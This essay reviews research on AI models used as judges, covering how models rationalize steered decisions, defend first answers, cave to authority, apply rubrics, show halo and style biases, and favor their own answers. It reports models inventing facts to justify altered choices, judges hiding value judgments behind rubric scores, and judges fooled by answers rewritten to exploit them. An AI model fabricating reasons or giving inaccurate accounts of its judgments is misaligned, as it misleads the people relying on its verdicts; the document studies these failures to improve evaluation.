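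The reasoning usually adapted to the new decision. When a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" but the only available tool changed the volume, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play the song. After the researchers pushed it toward using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In one set of tests on this model, two LLM judges agreed on how to classify 58 such reversals, and in 53 they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support its action. When one of Cox and colleagues' models was similarly pushed to accept a statement, it claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

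These are unusually clear cases of rationalization, because the researchers know what caused the decision and can see that the model's reasons are about something else. But both teams kept intervening while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the final choice directly rather than an early decision. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the intervention just before the answer to tell which happened. They also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

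To show that reasoning has little or no effect on the verdict, researchers would need a different experiment. They would have to keep the case fixed, replace the model's reasoning with equally plausible reasoning for the opposite conclusion, and find that the verdict almost never changed. The police department could run this test by replacing the model's criteria with a list that ranks education first. If the model still chose A, its original criteria probably hadn't mattered much either.

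### Whether a model defends its first answer

People who have announced an opinion often respond to questions by bolstering it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also hold on to a position they have taken. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had agreed or disagreed, or they withheld that model's answer, before letting Gemma answer again.

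The researchers left Gemma's first answer in its context in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Because the model has no memory outside its context, the replacement erased the answer completely, which no experimenter can do with a person.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the other model disagreed, those rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible and it received no new information.

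Gemma did more than copy the answer it saw. In an easier task, choosing the even number out of two, it switched answers 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they left the answer alone. In the latitude task, seeing the first answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the answer appeared to be its own, and not when the researchers said it came from a different model.

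Yet the same model gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement. In this example, that would take it down to about 37% and make it switch. After agreement, its confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. GPT-4o showed both the attachment to its own answer and the overreaction to disagreement.

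Longer pieces of writing can influence later judgments too. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Some prompts assigned a side, while others said that GPT-4o could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, after being told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

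GPT-4o's ratings were higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, by 3.2 standard deviations when it had no choice of essay and 4.2 when it nominally had one. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 scale points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one. The team found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

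Lehr and colleagues see the effect of choice as similar to the human drive to be consistent, because people also change their attitudes more when they believe they acted freely. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* objects that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have large effects on a model even if it has nothing like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr's team answers that it never claimed the model was sentient and that new data contradict the objection.

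The dispute is mostly about the extra effect of choice, which was large for positive essays but small for negative ones. The ratings shifted a great deal even without choice, possibly because a model that has just written 600 words of praise tends to keep praising. An instruction to disregard the earlier text did not remove its influence, and this result matters more for criteria-first judgment.

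### When someone challenges or watches the model

Kumaran and colleagues' two findings suggest that a model may stick to its answer too firmly when left alone and give it up too easily when challenged. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports this pattern in LLM judges. Their verdicts stayed the same when researchers repeated the question neutrally, but often reversed when they were challenged, especially by someone who claimed authority. The reversals also made the judges agree less with human preferences. The police department's model may therefore give an uninformative answer when asked "Are you sure?", especially if a police chief has told it that it is wrong.

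People also escalate their commitment by continuing to fund a failing project because they chose it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of this. Playing a financial executive, the model invested $10 million in one of two divisions. It then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. In the prompt, senior management was watching closely and the executive's job depended on sound judgment. Similar pressure had made people escalate more.

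The model did not escalate its commitment to a failing division. A division that had done badly received an average of $4.65 million of the new money, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the first choice and nobody threatened the executive's job. A division that had done well received about $14 million in both cases.

Other versions of the test gave very different results. The paper reports escalation in 99.2% of cases when two copies of the model deliberated as equals, compared with 46.2% when one only advised the other. These figures need checking because the same table gives the consumer division's average share of the money as 99% in one group, 46% in the other and 49% overall, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size.

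In another version, the model played a vice president who had championed the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. It gave the division 69% of the budget on average. Barkett and colleagues did not run this scenario without the personal details, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The stock options also gave the character an ordinary selfish reason to fund the division.

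Another weakness of borrowed experiments is that a model may recognize them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested several well-known psychological effects in models and found one that appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A single sentence assigning a persona could also remove or reverse an effect. The investment test kept the original experiment's dates, 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognized it, along with the response psychologists expect from people and the one they consider rational.

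No published experiment seems to have repeated Tetlock's central test with a language model. That would mean telling the model, before it makes a judgment, that it will have to justify that judgment to someone. The warning about senior management is fairly close, but it was a threat of consequences rather than a request for reasons, and only the executive who had made the first investment received it.

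Another study that comes close to this question is *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which models judged how far to trust other people's reports. Telling a model that it would be scored on accuracy, without showing it which reports had turned out to be true, made its results worse in most cases. This tested accountability for outcomes, so it doesn't show what a demand for reasons would do.

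Models may respond to an audience differently from people. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so a superior's disagreement can influence it only as information. Tetlock's participants, by contrast, wanted approval. However, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. If so, models could accommodate an audience even with nothing at stake.

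### Criteria that stay in the context

None of these experiments had a model commit to criteria, so applying their results to criteria-first prompting is an inference. But a list of criteria, like a first answer or an essay, is text that the model has written and that remains in its context while it judges, so it probably has some of the same influence on the judgment.

That pull can be useful. If the department's model ranked experience first before it saw any applications, keeping the list in view may stop it from changing its standards when the ninth applicant writes charmingly. But if it wrote the list after it had begun to favor A, the same pull would help A, and the model would probably favor A again if asked to reconsider in the same conversation. Telling it to ignore the list might not help much, as GPT-4o's essays suggest.

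The department can repeat the judgment with blind criteria in a new conversation, where the model sees neither the list nor the first verdict, and compare the results. If the model now picks B, the department still has to work out which verdict was better, but it has learned that the first one depended on more than the files.

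## Whether the stated criteria determine the verdict

A model can write sensible criteria before it sees any applications, score both applicants on each criterion, and still choose the applicant its scores don't favor. If the police department's model scores B above A on everything and recommends A, the mistake is obvious. But the scores are usually mixed, and then almost any single verdict is consistent with them under some set of weights. Checking whether a model's verdicts generally follow from its scores therefore requires looking at many verdicts together.

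### Predicting verdicts from scores

One test estimates the weights from the judge's behavior. For each case, the judge has given scores f₁, f₂ and so on for the criteria, and an overall verdict o, also expressed as a number. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict the verdicts:

o = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error

This is the weighted sum with the weights worked out afterwards. The share of variance explained, R², measures how well it predicts:

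R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average)

R² is 1 when the scores predict every verdict exactly and 0 when they predict no better than guessing the average verdict every time.

A judge might combine scores in a more complex way, such as penalizing very low accuracy scores disproportionately or valuing brevity only in correct answers. A second regression allows for this by adding the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores.

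In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four models judged answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The judges compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all on the same five-step scale. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports that R² in this experiment ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

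| Judge | R², scores only | R², with squares and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The 0.10 therefore describes DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning turned off, and the figure with reasoning on is 0.29. All four models are now old. Squared and interaction terms added less than 0.04 for every judge, so more complex combinations of the same scores account for little of what else influenced the verdicts.

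A low R² has several possible causes, so the 2026 paper goes too far in treating the unexplained part as implicit bias from outside the rubric. A hidden criterion, such as length, would lower R², but so would randomness. Following the prompt could lower it too, because the prompt told the judges to think about how to weight the criteria for each task. A judge that gave the most weight to correctness in a coding question and to style in a poem would be following that instruction, but a regression that fits one set of weights to all 500 questions counts the difference as error. Feuer and colleagues also define a version that estimates separate weights for clusters of similar questions, which could help distinguish these explanations.

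Formatting failures may account for some of DeepSeek's low value. When the researchers' program could not find a score in a judge's answer, it recorded "no preference". This happened with 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's scores, depending on the set-up, and with only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. When the program could read only the verdict or only the scores, this substitution weakened the link between them.

R² also depends on how much the verdicts vary. Suppose a judge's verdicts always depart from the weighted sum of its scores with an error variance of 0.25. If the scores account for another 0.75 of variance, R² is 0.75. If the answers are so alike that the scores account for only 0.05, R² falls to 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17, even though the judge follows its criteria as closely as before. In some set-ups, the judges compared GPT-4 with mostly small models, so they may often have given much the same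 verdict.

A high R² doesn't prove that a judge is principled either. A judge that first decides A is better, and then marks A as better on every criterion, would produce an R² close to 1. The regression shows that scores and verdicts are correlated, but not which came first. Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, which gives some reason to worry about this. Scores that are so highly correlated can't show which criteria mattered to a judge.

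A leaderboard hides this problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgments into Elo ratings, a chess system that ranks players by their wins and losses, the ratings on the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Averaging over hundreds of questions probably cancels most of the departures from the criteria in single cases. That may be good enough for ranking language models, but it doesn't help an applicant who gets one verdict.

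### When the criteria conflict

Sometimes the stated criteria don't settle the verdict. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathtub with bleach, and the rubric lists safety and concision. Answer A warns at some length against mixing bleach with ammonia, so it passes only on safety. Answer B gives the steps in two lines with no warning, so it passes only on concision.

If safety has weight s and concision has the rest, A's lead is

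s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

so A wins if s is above 0.5, and B wins if it is below. A rubric that only names the two criteria allows both results. If it also said that safety counts for at least 0.6, A would lead by at least 0.2 under every permitted weighting and would clearly win. If it allowed anything from 0.4 to 0.7, A's lead could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, and there would again be no winner.

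In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) generalize this into a test. A rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it permits favors the same option. When the rubric gives no weights, they use the strict Pareto rule, under which an option wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the options are equal on every criterion, the judge should call them equal. If each option is better on some criterion, the judge should say that the criteria don't determine a winner.

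To test whether judges follow this rule, Pan and colleagues generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. A program could check all five pass-or-fail criteria, which included correctness, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer passed a criterion that the other failed. The judges saw only a list of which answer had the advantage on each criterion, so they could not misread an answer. Their instructions stated the Pareto rule and prohibited weights, priorities and majority votes.

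Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. When there was a conflict, they should always have declined to choose, but they picked a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

Many of those picks depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the labels, GLM-4-9B picked the same position both times in 766 conflicts, so it chose a different answer each time. Across the six models, 577 picks stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all were for the answer that led on more criteria. In the 518 conflicts where each answer led on the same number of criteria, no model chose the same answer both times.

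In the bleach example, suppose the rubric also lists a friendly tone, and B has it. B now leads by two criteria to one. A judge that counts criteria gives them equal weights, so it picks B and treats safety as worth less than concision and tone combined. Pan and colleagues caution that the pattern describes what the models did, not how they arrived at it, but it looks more like a simple default than favoritism. Still, whoever wrote the rubric may have meant a missing safety warning to count for more than a stiff tone.

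Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors, with three models breaking the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. But the instructions had spelled out the rule, which few rubrics do. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the actual answers in 200 conflicting pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. With the Pareto rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named one in 176 of 400 cases, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 cases, it mentioned no assumption about which criterion mattered more. The two prompts also required different output formats, which may explain some of the difference.

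Nothing prohibited the judge from naming a winner, and someone who asks which answer is better usually wants one named. But the judge should have disclosed that it had to add a value judgment of its own to choose. Otherwise, anyone who reads the rubric, the scores and the winner will think the rubric and scores determined the choice. In a hiring decision, a liking for A could influence that undisclosed judgment without changing any score.

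Explicit rules also have a limit, because the model applies them to its own scores. Pan and colleagues took 23 conflicts from the MultiPref dataset in which four people had agreed on which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was less harmful. Even with the Pareto rule in its instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because in each of those cases it had scored the answers differently from the four people and found no conflict.

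People follow their own scores quite closely by this standard. In 2,707 comparisons where the Pareto rule gave a winner and the rater had an overall preference, the two disagreed only 0.6% of the time. The rule disagreed with the original rater's preference 28.8% of the time when it was applied to the average scores of three other raters instead. Much of the disagreement between careful judges may therefore come from the scores they give rather than from how they combine them.

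### Whether the scores depend on the wording

If the scores matter this much, they should reflect the rubric's descriptions. The numbers on a scale only label descriptions such as "excellent" or "poor", so changing the numbers should not change which description a judge picks.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scales, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5, while keeping the wording of the criteria the same. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back, then compared it with the original score. They also ran the original scale twice, because models don't always repeat their own scores. They measured bias as how much less often a judge's scores agree across the reversal than across two identical runs.

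For example, Gemma-4-31B gave a summary the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the ordinary scale, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's scores matched across the reversal at a similar rate, 81.9%, but they matched only 86.2% of the time when it repeated the ordinary scale, a drop of just 4.3 points.

Kim and colleagues paired seven judges with five benchmarks. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 pairings and made no difference in the other. The drop exceeded 2 points, the researchers' allowance for noise, in 30 pairings. The largest drop was 33 points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. When scoring summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected on consistency with the source text, which they could check, and most affected on coherence or relevance.

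The result shows that the number itself has some influence on the score, but not that ordinary scores are off by this much. Most familiar scales run upwards, so a judge may misread one that runs downwards, as a visitor might misread German school grades, where 1 is the best. Other choices about the scale also matter. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

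Judges using the same rubric can also give very different totals. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies, each worth 200 of the 1,000 points. On average, the harshest model scored the essays 219 points lower than the most lenient. All 12 models' scores still correlated about equally with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because correlation doesn't depend on how harsh a judge is overall. Even a model update could change the standard, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

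With a pass mark of 600 and Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge, 56% of all essays would have failed despite passing by the human scores. Correcting for the model's average harshness, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing by the human scores. The rubric therefore does not determine the results in any useful sense, since about a quarter of them still depended on the choice of judge.

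### One impression across every criterion

The high correlations between criteria in Feuer and colleagues' experiment could come from a halo effect, where one overall impression influences every score. But good essays also tend to be good in several ways, so correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect.

Sunkavalli's audit used a statistical model to try to separate the two. The model estimated each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each competency's difficulty, and predicted every score from these estimates. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency also tends to do so on the others, the residuals correlate. The audit measured halo as the average of these correlations.

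Halo averaged 0.26 across the 12 models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli had preregistered a comparison with trained human raters, using their scores on two sets of American school essays. The raters' halo was close to zero in one set (0.00 to 0.07) and 0.26 in the other, or 0.148 with the sets pooled. The models' average exceeded the pooled figure by slightly more than the 0.10 he had required to conclude that models had more halo than people.

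But the models had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had scored English essays on other traits. Sunkavalli therefore had models score the American essays on the same traits the human raters had used, and analyzed the model and human scores together.

| Essays | Median halo, models | Halo, two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First American set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
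| Second American set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now the people had more halo than the models. Their halo had risen from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their scores had not changed. A likely reason is that the estimate of an essay's quality depends on who rates it, so when most of the raters are language models, it leans toward the models' scores. A person who thinks an essay is better than those scores imply will then score it above the prediction on every trait, which looks like halo even if the person judged each trait separately.

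Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and points out a weakness in his procedure. He ran the second comparison only after he knew the result of the first, and might not have run it if the first had found no excess. We can safely say that the models' scores reflect a common impression, but not that they do so more than people's scores.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for conflicting criteria is to say in advance how to resolve them, which doesn't require exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried a rule that gives each of four criteria a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. If one answer is better on three criteria and worse on the fourth, it always wins, because the three together weigh at least 0.6 and the fourth at most 0.4. If it is better on two, worse on one and equal on the last, the two could weigh 0.2 each and the one 0.4. The answers would then tie, so the rule leaves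 the pair undecided.

They applied the rule to 30,425 human comparisons from the HUMAINE dataset, in which people had scored two options on four criteria and named an overall winner. The Pareto rule decided 78.0% of the comparisons, and adding the weight range raised this to 80.5%. Among comparisons with an overall winner, the Pareto rule disagreed with the person's choice 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the cases decided only by adding the weight range. Those cases are harder, so deciding them brings some extra error.

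Someone also has to choose the range of weights, and that choice affects the verdicts. In another version, the weight of the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety could go up to 0.55. The other three criteria could then no longer override it automatically, because together they might have only 0.45 of the weight. The rule gave no verdict in any of the 238 cases where those three opposed it.

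A tie-breaking rule such as "safety comes first" is simpler and suits pass-or-fail criteria. On a finer scale it can go badly wrong, because an answer scoring 9.1 on safety would beat one scoring 9.0, however long and confused the first answer was. The rubric would need to set a minimum difference in safety scores for the rule to apply.

Declining to choose also makes work for a person, who must then look at the case, but this may be a good use of their time. Pan and colleagues used equal weights to decide 26,710 HUMAINE comparisons. The 2,222 (8%) that the weight range would have left undecided contained 54% of the errors.

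The usual remedy for halo is to score each criterion in a separate conversation. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive models on 125 essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo decreased in five of the six models. Scoring five competencies separately takes four extra calls per essay. His audit cost about $460 for 110,571 calls, or 0.4 cents each, so the extra calls would add less than 2 cents per essay. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that separate scoring increased the cost by far less than it increased the number of requests.

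Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, so the benefit of separate scoring is less certain than its cost. On graded scales, the models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* agreed more with one another than with human labels, whether they scored criteria separately or together. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores dramatically but hardly changed how the judges ranked the models they were evaluating. Separate scoring therefore matters most when someone will use the individual scores, for example to tell a student what to work on.

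Scoring each answer on both the original and the reversed scale, then averaging the results, counters a judge's bias toward certain numbers but takes twice as many judgments. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 pairings of judge and benchmark, though mostly by small amounts, and averaging two scores might help even without the reversal.

The last remedy is to have a program add up the scores, as the Open Rubric System does. This takes almost no effort and makes the regression test unnecessary. A program can also apply the Pareto rule or a weight range, and report a conflict instead of hiding it. But it can't correct inflated scores, and it stops an honest judge from acting on something the rubric leaves out. The department could also ask the model for an overall verdict that doesn't count, and have someone read the files whenever that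 verdict differs from the total.

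## Whether criteria keep out labels, style and self-preference

A total can be biased even if a program adds up the scores correctly, because something irrelevant may have raised one of them. Suppose each file in the police department's pile has a note about who helped write it, and the note in A's file names a well-known career consultancy. The note should not affect the verdict, and a researcher can check whether it does by changing only the note.

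### Labels on two equally good summaries

Tapwal and colleagues did this with summaries of documents. Their judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr. Each made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

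A language model wrote both summaries, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences out of the document. The judges saw no labels, "true" labels (which were wrong about one summary), swapped labels, or a credible-looking badge that meant nothing. In a fifth condition, they judged with swapped labels and then saw the corrected ones.

The researchers compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the prompt also named four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, the evidence lock, the judge scored both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only its locked notes, and added the scores with equal weights. The table gives the range across the five models.

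| | Direct verdict | Named criteria | Evidence lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with "true" labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Verdicts that changed after corrected labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward a confident-sounding summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

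Naming criteria helped when there were no labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict never called a tie, although the printed prompt allowed it, while judges with named criteria usually recognized that the summaries were about equally good and called a tie. Most of those ties disappeared when labels were added, but they remained with the evidence lock. With the lock, Gemma, for example, called 937 ties without labels and 925 with them.

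For the last two rows, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone, without changing the facts. Judges with named criteria moved further toward the altered summary than judges with no criteria. Their explanations also matched the cue more often, for instance by praising the padded summary for its detail. With padding, 48% to 70% of explanations did this with named criteria, compared with 30% to 55% with direct verdicts and 15% to 26% with the evidence lock.

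The labels seemed to affect explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, but the measurements of this effect are hard to interpret. The researchers scored the distance between two explanations from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite) and found average distances of 0.75 to 0.81. These figures are implausibly high, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this scale. The researchers also measured the share of explanations that resembled a description of the favored label more than a description of the other label. This share was about 43% for Mistral and at most 10% for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr. Without the same figure for unlabeled summaries, it is unclear whether 43% is high.

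### Problems with the experiment

The measure that Tapwal and colleagues rely on most makes the differences between procedures look larger than they are. It compares the verdicts with and without a cue, and asks what share of the movement went toward the option the cue favors:

anchoring = toward / (toward + away + into ties)

Anchoring counts only increases in verdicts. If the favored summary gains verdicts and neither of the other outcomes does, anchoring is 1 whether the gain is 10 per 100 or 1 per 100. Under padding, anchoring was 0.90 to 0.97 with named criteria and 0.35 to 0.70 with direct verdicts. The shifts in the table are a better guide than this large gap, and their ranges overlap.

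A judge that never calls a tie can only score 0 or 1, because whatever one summary gains the other loses. The scores between 0.35 and 0.70 therefore imply that judges giving direct verdicts started calling ties under padding, or that the researchers calculated something differently.

Swapping the labels hardly changed the judges' preference, though it should have reversed it if they preferred whichever summary had the language-model label. Across the five models, judges giving direct verdicts chose summary 1 between 750 and 1,000 times with either set of labels. With named criteria, the range was 660 to 920 for the "true" labels and 645 to 898 for the swapped ones. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, since judges giving direct verdicts split almost evenly without them, but the judges were apparently not following the labels' content. Or the tables may contain an error, because the researchers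 are inconsistent about which summary the swapped labels favor.

This affects how to interpret the most striking result, that verdicts changed after a correction. When Mistral gave direct verdicts, it chose summary 1 every time, whether the labels were swapped or "true". If it had only been following labels, correcting them should have changed nothing, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts. More likely, it treated the correction as a sign that its answer was wrong. Similarly, in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 changed its answers too easily after another model disagreed.

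The researchers describe the procedure with named criteria as requiring notes and scores on each criterion before the verdict. But the printed prompt only lists the four criteria and asks which summary is better, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation. A judge following that prompt had no opportunity to work through the criteria in writing before giving its verdict. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against criteria-first prompting in general, though it is decent evidence that listing criteria isn't enough.

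The evidence lock added written notes, quotations, separate scores and a fixed sum all at once, and no other version had the notes without the lock, so we can't tell which of these helped. The labels were still in the prompt while the judge wrote its notes, so the lock did not hide them.

Some of the lock's stability may come from tied scores. Two similar summaries will often get the same whole-number scores, so their totals tie whatever the label says. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that nearly always calls a tie would also look very stable. The experiment lacks a test of whether the lock still identifies the better summary when one is clearly better. The researchers did compare language-model summaries with those of the older programs, and the judges chose the language model's at least 97% of the time, but the researchers don't specify in the results which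 procedure the judges used.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals, ran each test only once and studied only summarization. The gap between the lock and the other procedures is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The gap between named criteria and no criteria is only a few percentage points in five small models, so it should count for much less until someone replicates it.

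### Why a vague criterion can make things worse

There is still a good reason to expect this kind of failure. Suppose two summaries are equally good and each of the four criteria has a weight of 0.25. Someone pads one summary, and the judge gives it one extra point for completeness. Its total rises by

0.25 × 1 = 0.25

and it wins. Length was not on the list, so officially it had a weight of zero, but it counted through the score for completeness. The explanation would look fine too, because "more complete" is exactly the sort of reason the prompt asked for.

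A fluency criterion can do the same for tone. A confident sentence is easy to read, so a judge can sincerely rate it as more fluent even though the confidence adds nothing to the content. Tapwal and colleagues suspect that the assertive tone earned extra credit in this way. The judge could still have preferred the confident summary without a list of criteria, but with the list, it had to look for a difference in fluency and count any it found as relevant.

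The criteria also included conciseness, which should have counted against padding. The judges still shifted toward the padded summaries, so any penalty they applied was too small. When criteria conflict, a judge can justify either verdict by citing one of them.

A narrower criterion leaves less room for tone to influence the judgment. If the criterion were whether every sentence is grammatical, a confident tone could not raise the score. But like the classroom rubric, it would measure something narrower than good writing.

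*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found a similar trade-off in LLM judges given rubrics or reference answers. The judges became more accurate on ordinary examples but less accurate on examples altered to mislead them. The biases it identified included the halo effect and one caused by gaps in the rubric. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, larger reasoning models were, surprisingly, more vulnerable to these biases. If so, small size may not explain why Tapwal and colleagues' judges did badly.

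### Newer and larger judges

No published study seems to have tested the evidence lock on a current frontier model. The closest test of criteria and irrelevant cues is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which used five 2026 models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges received a prompt with six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

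Like Kim and colleagues with their reversed scales, the researchers allowed for chance. They took the share of verdicts that changed when they added a cue and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the test unchanged. By this measure, model names had almost no effect. Attaching a famous current model's name to the worse answer and an old, weak model's name to the better one changed 1 or 2 verdicts per 100 in four of the judges, and 6 in Claude Haiku 5.5.

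Style still mattered a great deal. The next table shows how often the median judge chose the better answer before and after the researchers altered it.

| Change to the better answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant padding | 97% | 85% |
| An invented citation | 67% | 31% |
| An emotional tone | 97% | 30% |

The new judges scored padded answers lower, whereas the smaller models had scored them higher. This makes it harder to raise a bad answer's score by padding it, but it also means that telling the judges to ignore length did not work. Some of these penalties are reasonable rather than biased, since redundant text is a real fault and marking down an answer for a made-up source is often sensible.

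Even the effect of tone is partly defensible. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry version began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Someone who asked a simple question might reasonably find a politer answer more helpful, even if it was muddled. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that the rewriting may have made the answers less clear. But none of the six criteria mentions tone, and all the answers were supposed to remain correct. A judge that chooses the muddled answer is putting politeness above clarity, which the rubric neither requires nor forbids.

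This experiment had no version without criteria, so it can't show whether the six criteria helped. To test whether separating them helps, the researchers asked eight decision models about one criterion at a time and averaged the results. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Emotional tone still biased all eight, and the average effect of the cues changed by only a few points in either direction.

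Stronger judges seem to have fewer biases. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a large model rewrite bad answers to appeal to a judge, study the judge's mistakes and propose new biases to test. They confirmed 48 biases in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version, though they leniently counted any increase in the judge's error rate as confirmation. When they used the method to build a harder benchmark, four of five strong models did no better than guessing. Ordinary answers would fool judges less often, because the benchmark was designed to fool them, but anyone who wants a judge to favor their answer has the same incentive to search for its weaknesses.

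The weaknesses also differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and found that the effect of length depends on the model family. A department that adds "ignore length" to its rubric because one model scores padded answers too high could get worse judgments from a model that already scores them too low.

### When judges grade their own work

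AI judges favor their own answers even on criteria that leave nothing to interpret, so vague criteria can't be the whole problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer the same tasks and then judge all the answers, including their own. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families, and the strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old.

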